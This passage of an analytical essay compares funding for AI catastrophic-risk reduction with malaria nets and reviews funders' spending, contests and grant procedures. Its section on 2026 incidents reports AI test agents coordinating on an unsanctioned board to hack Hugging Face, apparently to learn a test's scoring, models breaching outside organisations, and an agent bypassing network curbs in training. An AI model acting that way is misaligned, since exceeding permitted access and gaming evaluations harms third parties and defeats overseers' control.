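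This is a fair criticism only if someone uses the argument to compare causes. Chappell leaves open what the response should be, and he was addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing. His appeal to uncertainty works well against them. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* similarly criticises people who say that nobody can predict what AI will do and then conclude that everything will be fine. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a probability near zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 2 percent and 40 percent.

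Linchuan Zhang, the researcher known online as Linch whose funding threshold Lifland borrowed, also looked for the simplest argument he could find. Zhang (2026), in *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, claims that:

- large technology companies are building AI systems that will be better than humans at almost all economically and militarily important tasks
- many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world
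- developers can't specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do
- "This can all end very badly."

The first half of the argument largely overlaps with Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives. To support the claim about goals, Zhang points out that AI systems have rapidly become better at planning, and that companies and governments have enormous economic and military reasons to continue. The point about specifying and verifying what systems want roughly matches Carlsmith's premise that safe agents are difficult to build. Carlsmith's remaining premises, about actual harm, permanent loss of power and how bad that would be, all fall under the claim that things "can" end badly. On Carlsmith's original figures, those premises reduce the probability from 21 to 5 percent. A reader who accepts everything else Zhang says could still think the chance of catastrophe is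 20 percent, 5 percent or much less.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is even shorter. Its two premises are that AI will probably change every aspect of life extremely quickly, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful groups want different things. It concludes only that the result could be terrible for people, and the writer deliberately avoids estimating how likely that is. The writer recommends peace, the rule of law, governments able to handle surprises, and a better understanding of the technology. Because the argument doesn't specify where the danger will come from, a donor persuaded by it might prefer to fund competent institutions over research on power-seeking agents.

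### Where people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. For AI's effect on jobs, the figure was 37 percent.

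Speakers on existential risk disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures, which Carlsmith's premise about permanent disempowerment also depends on.

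This fits Yglesias's view that the dispute over AI is mainly about facts. But the guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, and language models did the sorting, with two people checking the extracted arguments for 30 speakers. Across all interview topics, about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Numbering the premises, as Carlsmith does, at least makes them easier to find.

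### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account the following month in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

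These incidents give some support to Carlsmith's premise that people can build the agents he describes. Hacking is one of the tasks he lists as a source of power, and the agents at Hugging Face carried out an attack in the real world. But the incidents don't show that AI systems can outperform the best humans at hacking, let alone at politics or military strategy.

These incidents are also evidence about how hard it is to build agents that stay within their limits. Both companies had strong reasons to stop their agents from breaking into other organisations' computers, and they failed to do so. This weakens Thorstad's suggestion that a good grasp of human instructions will keep AI systems from going badly wrong. However, these were tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's were misconfigured, so the failure was partly due to how the companies had set up the tests. According to METR, the main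 aim of the Hugging Face attack seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Pursuing such a narrow goal by harmful means falls short of seeking control over humanity.

The evidence on whether people will correct such failures is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September another agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Carlsmith expected warning signs like these. He thought people might respond well enough to prevent worse harm, but that competition could also lead some developers to take the risk anyway.

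None of this shows how likely AI is to cause human extinction. A break-in at one company is far below Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion in damage, and gives no direct evidence about whether AI systems could keep power against the combined resistance of governments, companies and the public. If the incidents persuaded someone to raise from 40 to 60 percent the probability that safe agents are much harder to build, Carlsmith's original total would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. If they were certain of his first three premises and kept his other figures, the total would be about 25 percent. But someone equally certain of those premises who saw only a 1 percent chance of serious harm growing into a permanent loss of human power would get a total of 0.6 percent.

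## Coefficient Giving's spending on AI risk

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which had made AI a priority five years earlier. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving now gives more than five times as much to AI work as to biosecurity, its other large programme on catastrophic risk. It did not base this priority on a settled estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, or on a calculation that AI safety saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets.

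### Two ways of choosing

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained how he compares very different causes in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Someone using sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model and accepts whatever follows from their best guesses. Someone using cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any that is very uncertain, however large the benefit it implies.

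In his example, one charity vaccinates children against rotavirus and another does research that might help people settle space. A sequence thinker halves the estimated value of the vaccines twice, to allow for optimistic evidence and management problems, which leaves a quarter of it. They cut the estimate for space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn, because it is speculative and has less support from experts and past experience, which leaves one part in 8,000. They still choose space research if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines. A cluster thinker considers the same facts, but treats the space calculation as one weak point in that charity's favour and chooses the vaccines.

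Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions. One missing or overestimated step can ruin a long calculation, and successful forecasters usually combine several models. He also imagines a drunk person who reasons their way to jumping from a height. That person would do better to distrust any argument for such an unusual act. But he thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because explicit reasoning produces new ideas and lets other people find the mistakes. He at first dismissed longtermists' views on the worst global risks as naive chains of logic, but later decided they had done more research than he realised.

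For a cluster thinker, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a trillion trillion future lives strengthens the case for AI safety little more than a far smaller number would. Cluster thinking keeps a funder from staking everything on one guess, but outsiders can't check the result. Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith can change one of his six probabilities, whereas Karnofsky admits that he finds it hard to explain even to himself how he weighs his perspectives.

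### The 2016 case for AI

Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI met Open Philanthropy's three tests for a cause. A cause should be *important* (it greatly affects many people), *neglected* by other funders, and *tractable* (a donor can do something useful about it).

He considered the cause important because of "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He expected the effects to be mostly good, but thought that misuse or an accident could cause a global catastrophe, though his rough impression was that such an accident wasn't very likely. He still thought the stakes were so much higher than in Open Philanthropy's work on US policy that they outweighed the low chance of work on AI mattering within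 20 years.

He also found few organisations working on the danger and no other large private funder apart from Elon Musk, who was by then focused on OpenAI. His main doubt had long been whether research could help, since work on the systems of 2016 might be useless for later ones. He changed his mind partly because researchers could name problems to start on. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward might eventually tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might behave well in every test until it could do so. Even if that research failed, grants could fund the training of people who would be useful later.

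Karnofsky's argument is closer to Nanda's short argument than to Greaves and MacAskill's. He doesn't rely on an estimate of the number of future lives, or estimate how much a given sum would reduce the risk. He didn't need the second estimate because he was committing mainly senior staff time and planned to review the decision after about a year. The same argument gives much weaker support for spending $1 billion a year.

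Karnofsky listed several ways he could be wrong. His advisers and the effective altruism movement might be an echo chamber, AI companies might do all the useful work themselves, and publicity might lead to harmful regulation. His team looked for critics among AI researchers and, in 25 conversations, met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers whom they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations are weak evidence of how common scepticism was.

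### Splitting the budget

A funder who finds AI risk important still has to decide how much to spend on other causes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving.

He uses hens to illustrate the problem. Open Philanthropy had estimated that each dollar spent on campaigns aimed at companies could spare 200 hens from cages. If each hen's life is 25 percent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. GiveWell's best charity needed about $100 to save one year of human life. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity for someone who values hens and humans equally, 100 times as cost-effective for someone who values a human 100 times as much as a hen, and worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter.

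Following the most favoured worldview would put all the money into one cause. Karnofsky's main objection is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget would do 1 unit of good in nine of them and 5 units in the best:

- Splitting the money equally does 9 + 5 = 14 units of good.
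- Putting all of it into the best does 2 × 5 = 10 units.

On these assumptions, splitting does more good unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 100 times as good, concentrating does 200 units of good and splitting does 109. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as nets, so anyone who fully trusts that estimate has no reason to split on these grounds. Karnofsky doesn't fully trust such estimates, so his case for splitting depends on his earlier case for cluster thinking.

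He also argues on moral grounds that people with different values might agree, before knowing which of them would become rich, that whoever did would give some money to each person's favourite cause. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose only half of what it could have achieved, while the others would gain a great deal.

By 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half of all available capital go to "long-termist" grants, which staff would judge by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects. About a tenth would go to straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision.

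Open Philanthropy also explained that it couldn't just average the worldviews, because the same beliefs can lead to opposite budgets depending on the unit of value. Suppose a chicken's life is worth 1 percent of a human's on one view and nothing on the other. Someone who gives the first view a 10 percent chance of being right and measures everything in human lives will value a chicken at 0.1 percent of a human, which is enough to justify a lot of spending on chickens. If they measure everything in chicken lives instead, a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens on the second view, and chickens get almost no weight in the average.

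Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, treats this difficulty as the most compelling reason to split funding among worldviews. The funder has four, covering global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard.

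Coefficient Giving therefore funds AI work because it takes the catastrophic-risk worldview seriously, not because it has compared causes and found that the next dollar does more good on AI risk than on nets. Our donor can't rely on the same reasoning, because a gift of $1 million is too small to exhaust the best projects in any cause. Coefficient Giving also suggests that smaller donors may do well to concentrate on one area.

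### The figures

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* has the most recent totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| AI's share of the two | 85% | 84% | – |

"Fieldbuilding" means training people and helping organisations grow. AI's share hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 because both programmes roughly doubled. The 2026 figures cover different periods, but if biosecurity reached $200 million by the end of the year, AI's share would be about 83 percent.

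These categories don't cover everything. Coefficient Giving doesn't specify whether the AI figures include grants for AI policy, which has had its own team. The two rows are also not clearly separate, since some AI grants pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The figures are commitments, which may take years to spend. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that try to evade it, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

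AI is a much smaller share of Coefficient Giving's total budget. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before. AI's share was therefore about a third in 2025 and roughly a quarter in 2024. AI and biosecurity together made up about 42 percent in 2025, less than the half that Open Philanthropy had planned for its long-termist grants, although that plan covered its capital over many years.

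In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expected to give to AI. If its remaining programmes, such as farm animal welfare and scientific research, received $500 million, AI's share would be about 38 percent. The largest grant in Coefficient Giving's history is for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

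### Reasons for the increase

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent most of his career there on global health and initially doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes in the 2025 letter that he kept half-expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He adds that extrapolating from recent growth is also how financial bubbles form.

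A year earlier, in its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy had admitted that its spending on technical AI safety was "too slow". It had struggled to hire senior staff and been disappointed by the results of earlier grants. It then decided that it had overlooked how much the prospects for research were improving as AI systems got better, since researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, accounting for about 60 percent of the growth in its AI giving that year.

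Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is on course to almost triple in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. It attributes the urgency to shorter AI timelines and to a possible wave of new donors whose money will do more good if organisations have already grown enough to use it. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff might spend their time helping to found new organisations.

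These two reasons partly conflict. If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, preparing for future donors is worth much less, and so are training programmes that take ten years to produce results. If it takes longer, there is more time to prepare for those donors but less reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams fund work that it believes is mostly worthwhile on longer timelines too.

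Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also compares AI safety with climate change. It estimates that philanthropists gave 20 times as much to reduce climate risk in 2023, about $9–15 billion, as they gave to AI safety in 2024, which implies that AI safety received $450–750 million. This is good evidence that AI safety was a small field, but not that the next dollar does more good there. Climate projects might be better value despite the larger total, or good AI projects might be scarce. The gap is also closing quickly. With $1 billion from Coefficient Giving alone, climate philanthropy at its 2023 level would be at most 9 to 15 times as large as AI safety philanthropy.

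In its explanation of worldviews, Coefficient Giving refers to "reducing risks that could affect future generations" and to events that could permanently limit humanity's potential. It doesn't mention future generations in its appeal for more AI funders or its account of the 2026 increase, where it argues that the technology is coming soon, that it is dangerous, and that too few people are preparing. Nanda and Alexander thought people should make the case this way in public. The change of emphasis since 2018 doesn't prove that the funder's motives have changed, because an organisation looking for new donors has reason to choose arguments that most people accept.

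### The missing comparison

Coefficient Giving now requires its global health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It gives no equivalent figure for AI, but we can work out what its AI spending would have to achieve to match that standard, counting only benefits to people now alive.

At $100 per year, $1 billion has to save ten million years of life. If all the danger falls within the next ten years, extinction would cost each of eight billion people about 28 years on average, using the earlier model of how long they have left. The $1 billion must then lower the risk by 4.5 in 100,000. If the danger is spread evenly over a century, the average loss is only about seven years and the spending has to achieve four times as much. Earlier estimates fall on both sides:

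| | Reduction in risk from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Needed if the danger falls within ten years | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| Needed if the danger is spread over a century | 18 in 100,000 |
| Lifland's assumption | 33 in 100,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's assumption | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lewis's assumption | 0.1 in 100,000 |

On Lifland's figures, the AI budget does more for present people than health grants that only just meet the standard. On the other two sets of figures it does less, so the funder would need to care somewhat about future generations, or about humanity's survival in its own right, to prefer the AI budget.

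Karnofsky's 2016 guess about diminishing returns makes Lifland's figure harder to rely on. He thought AI safety could use tens of millions of dollars a year well over the following decade, and that returns would fall sharply beyond that. Suppose spending $1 billion a year achieves only twice as much as spending $100 million. Each dollar of the extra $900 million then does, on average, a ninth as much good as each dollar of the first $100 million. Lifland based his estimate of $375 per life on spending of $100 million a year, so the extra money would save lives at about $3,400 each, not far below the roughly $4,100 for nets.

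The field has far more trained researchers than it did in 2016, and more capable systems to study. Coefficient Giving reports finding many projects it is excited about, and it still rejects good proposals. But some of the new money is for higher salaries, so that grantees can compete with AI companies for the same people, which is one way returns diminish. There are enough good proposals for the funder to spend $1 billion by its own standards, but that doesn't show how those standards compare with providing a year of healthy life for $100.

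### Money for global health

Some people in effective altruism worry that AI has taken funding from work to help the world's poorest people. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post that combined the grant records of several funders, at first reported that AI and other longtermist causes were taking funding from global health. Its 2025 figures, extrapolated from part of the year, implied that GiveWell would make about $195 million in grants. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to make $350 million, and the writer added the new data and withdrew some of the conclusions. GiveWell later reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it had committed $418 million in 2025, more than twice the original figure.

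The same records don't show a steady shift towards longtermist causes in the preceding years. One commenter calculated that grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9 percent for global health, 13 percent for longtermist causes and 23 percent for animal welfare, though global health lost the most in dollars. Within the longtermist total, the commenter found that funding rose for AI and stayed about the same for other risks. This puzzled a reader, because several well-known organisations working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk.

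These records can't settle the matter. Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of the organisation's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had warned that the database was becoming less accurate because it generally left out grants from donors other than Good Ventures.

Coefficient Giving's own standards are better evidence that global health was short of funding for a time. Until July 2026, it required global health grants to do twice as much good per dollar as it does now. For a health programme, that meant saving a year of healthy life for $50. The new standard is the same as in 2022–23, but in between, programmes that cost between $50 and $100 per year of healthy life no longer qualified. Growth in AI spending may have been part of the reason for the stricter standard, but so may decisions about how fast to spend the money overall.

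Coefficient Giving is increasing its funding for both AI and global health in 2026. Its AI commitments will be about six times as large as in 2024, and its $1 billion allocation to GiveWell is more than 11 times the $87 million it directed to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024. This is good evidence against the claim that AI is currently crowding out global health, though Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge and future budgets may differ. Money spent on AI could still have gone to global health instead. At the 2026 net grant's cost per death prevented, another $1 billion spent on nets would prevent roughly 240,000 deaths, or somewhat fewer as the best places to distribute nets ran out.

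Expectations about AI also explain part of the increase in global health spending. Coefficient Giving thinks that if advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less help later, which is a reason to spend health money sooner.

### Judging results

Coefficient Giving says that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback than many of the other areas it funds. Berger counts this as a modest extra reason to support it, while Otis Reid, who runs the global health programmes, thinks the cost-effectiveness standard already takes it into account. For AI, the funder's evidence is mostly about what its grantees have done:

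- Safety institutes and developers use Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of tests that it funded, to check new models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology.
- The UK's AI Security Institute now works on methods of controlling AI systems that Redwood Research pioneered.
- MATS, a research training programme, grew from five fellows to about 100 a year after a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

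These results are valuable, and they are evidence against Karnofsky's worry in 2016 that early work might be futile, because the field has grown and governments and companies use what it produces. But they don't measure how much safer people are as a result. Some MATS alumni would have entered the field anyway, and a test that reveals a dangerous skill helps only if someone acts on the result.

Coefficient Giving is also deciding faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Moving quickly makes sense if the danger is close, but it shortens the investigation before a grant, which is the main safeguard in a field where results rarely show that a grant was bad.

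Weak feedback also makes it hard to tell what would persuade Coefficient Giving to spend less. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent with moderate confidence, and at 1 percent with high confidence. Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views through an essay contest in 2023. But the funder doesn't derive its AI budget from a probability, so a lower estimate of the risk has no fixed effect on it. This makes the budget less sensitive to a bad estimate, but also to good criticism.

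### Dependence on a few donors

Good Ventures still provides most of the money. Other donors accounted for about 15 percent of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and about a fifth, or over $200 million, in 2025. In its appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures accounted for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said that it had been slow to fund technical safety research and was glad that a smaller fund had been making grants in the meantime.

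It also said that donors who come to it for advice can usually find AI projects two to five times as cost-effective as those Good Ventures funds at the margin. This is because Good Ventures declines some promising work, such as that of certain conservative policy groups, and because many organisations want most of their income to come from elsewhere. These reasons are plausible, but the estimate comes from an organisation trying to recruit donors. The estimate also compares AI grants only with one another. Our donor would still need to know how cost-effective Good Ventures' marginal AI grants are before using the estimate to choose between AI safety and nets.

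The new donors may not reduce the field's dependence on AI wealth. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. It expects further money from "extremely volatile assets", which it doesn't name, though Berger's letter links the expected surge in philanthropy to the AI boom. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the future money for health depends on the value of those assets, the share their owners give away and the share of those gifts that goes to global health. If each were half of what the funder expects, only an eighth of the money would arrive. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

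One advantage of this link for AI safety is that if AI progress stalls, the assets will probably lose value just as the danger becomes less urgent. The need for malaria programmes, however, won't fall with AI companies' share prices. GiveWell expects its total grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, about the size of Coefficient Giving's allocation, so a fall in the same assets could leave both AI safety researchers and bed-net programmes short of money in the same year.

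## How other funders test and apply their judgement about AI risk

Coefficient Giving doesn't tie its AI budget to any particular probability of catastrophe. In 2022 another funder published its probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who persuaded it to revise them far enough. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, held a smaller contest in 2023. Neither contest addressed who should get the money once a funder has decided to prioritise AI risk.

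### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it announced its prizes in September 2022, it admitted that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders hadn't examined closely enough. It thought its AI work might be "a misguided sideshow", or that it might be paying AI too little attention, and a better answer could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

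The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who led the fund and didn't claim that his colleagues shared them. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
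| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

Beckstead described these as fair betting odds rather than the output of a detailed model. He found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though he thought the total might be somewhat low. People who agreed with him could also win $200,000 from the fund for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions.

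A funder that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause may not be the best judge of essays arguing against it. The fund acknowledged this and arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, to read some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the entrant could still get $200,000 or more. The panel had no say over the fund's grants.

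Even if an essay had won, reducing AI risk might still have saved lives more cheaply than malaria nets. If the 15 percent also applied to AGI that arrives after 2070, the risk by 2100 would be 0.15 × 0.60, or 9 percent. On Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, saving a life would cost about $420, counting every catastrophe as extinction. Suppose two sceptical essays had each won $500,000, one by lowering the 15 percent to 7 and the other by lowering the 60 percent to 30. The risk would fall to 2.1 percent and the cost would rise to about $1,800, still less than half the cost of preventing a death with nets. The costs would be equal only if the 7 percent fell to about 3.

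The prizes also left out how much of the risk a given sum removes, which is the estimate that matters most to our donor. Lifland's and Lewis's estimates of this differ by a factor of about 33. Someone could have persuaded Beckstead that AI safety grants achieve very little and still not changed any of the three probabilities.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out how the fund would have responded to a good challenge. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, said it was very unlikely that anyone would receive a prize.

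### Open Philanthropy's contest

That November, Schukraft (2022) promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It would accept work posted since late September, so people who had written for the Future Fund could enter. Open Philanthropy kept two of the earlier questions, on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered $225,000 in total, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund prize. An essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying the point on which people disagreed, even if it didn't move a probability by a set amount.

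The contest attracted 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that financial markets don't expect AGI within 30 years, whether it turns out safe or dangerous. If investors did expect it, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates would be higher.
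- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems' abilities will suddenly outrun their safety training.
- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the default chance that AI systems will pretend to share their developers' aims below 1 percent.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) estimated the risk of an AI takeover from broader classes of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.
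- Alex Bates ($25,000) examined how uncertainty about each input affects forecasts of AI risk.

Several of these essays address weak points in the case for AI risk. Pope's challenges the analogy with natural selection that Erhardt relied on, and Wheaton's discusses deception, which Carlsmith was unsure about. Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

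Paying critics shows that a funder is willing to hear them, but it's harder to tell whether they changed its views. Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. When readers of *Announcing the Winners* asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that the organisation had no single view and that the winning essays together hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". He reported no new probability. One reader, who had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, couldn't tell which part of that essay the judges had found useful.

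The judges had disagreed widely from the start, with estimates ranging from about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The first range matches the Future Fund's thresholds. Replacing one judge with another could therefore have changed the estimate by as much as an essay needed to change it to win $500,000 under the earlier rules.

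A stricter test would have required Open Philanthropy to state in advance what it would spend on AI at probabilities of, say, 5, 15 and 50 percent. Without that commitment, its grants might not have changed even if an essay had changed every judge's mind. The judges may also have been right to keep their views, since even the best of 135 challenges can be unconvincing.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

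The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds in which Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, gives away his money on the advice of a panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put the total for that year at $34.33 million. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, looked at the websites of the 89 listed organisations and sorted the money by cause:

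| Cause | Best estimate | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% | $28.2–30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% | $2.3–2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | 0.5% | $0.03–0.29 million |
| Everything else, such as forecasting and longevity | $2.1 million | 6% | $1.3–2.9 million |

The low end of each range counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on that cause. The high end adds the full grant to any organisation that does some work on it, and the best estimate is the midpoint. This is one person's classification, but AI's share would be at least 82 percent even at the low end. JuanGarcia had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more money for nuclear risk and general resilience to disasters, though he hadn't analysed those years as closely.

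Twelve recommenders evaluated the applications. Each stated how much good another dollar would do at every organisation, and how that value would fall as the grant grew. Suppose a recommender gives organisation A 9 points per dollar for its first $100,000, 6 for its second and 3 for its third, and gives organisation B 7 for its first $100,000 and 4 for its second. With $300,000 to divide, the recommender would do the most good by funding the portions rated 9, 7 and 6, so A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000.

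Tallinn made similar judgements about the recommenders, stating how much he valued letting each direct more of his money. Software combined the two sets of figures and simulated how the grants would change if he relied more on one recommender or another. It also calculated what an average of all twelve would fund. The recommenders could revise their figures after talking to one another, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

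The procedure records disagreement that a committee might have hidden. Six recommenders worked on a main track, three on a track about fairness and three on a track about freedom. The freedom group directed $14 million, more than three times the top of the range that the fund had expected, while the fairness group directed $1.8 million. The freedom group also directed almost all of the $1.6 million that went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The six main-track recommenders directed $46,000 of it. An applicant's prospects therefore depend heavily on who reads the application and how much Tallinn trusts those readers.

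None of this tests whether AI should get 86 percent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants Tallinn's priorities before they apply, so the applications already reflect what he wants to fund. The 2026 round is somewhat broader. According to the grants directory Granted AI, it includes separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million each. Reserving this money guarantees other causes some funding, but it also means their applicants don't compete directly with AI safety groups.

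### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants in about nine years, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. The total is about as much as Tallinn's panel recommended in 2025 alone.

In a 2024 appeal for donations, the Long-Term Future Fund said it filled gaps that other funders left. It supported early-stage researchers, helped people change careers and paid for unusual projects that larger funders might consider too risky for their reputations. Many of those funders also had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fund especially wanted to pay for safety research outside AI companies, because people who work for a company, or hope to, may be less willing to criticise it.

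The fund estimated that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work at $100,000 each. Divided equally, that would support five to ten people in training or changing careers and two to five established independent researchers. The fund noted that the same money would deliver 200,000 to 250,000 bed nets, and acknowledged that a complete case for donating would also need cost-effectiveness estimates and direct comparisons.

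To help people now alive as much as the nets would, each of the ten person-years must lower the risk of extinction by three in a billion. A gap in the funding system is a reason to expect good unfunded projects, but not necessarily projects this effective. Other funders may have passed over some unfunded projects because they weren't very good.

The Long-Term Future Fund also tried to show what extra donations would pay for. *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives fictionalised versions of applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, such as one for a six-month stipend for independent research on deception in AI systems. Donors could expect their money to support projects of similar or slightly lower quality. These examples are more useful than a list of the fund's greatest successes, because extra money goes to borderline projects. Donors still have to judge for themselves how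 valuable such projects are.

The fund announced its closure in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was closing because its managers had other work they considered more valuable. He didn't want to hand the name to a new team, because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The old managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new scheme that uses the same procedure as Tallinn's rounds. The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

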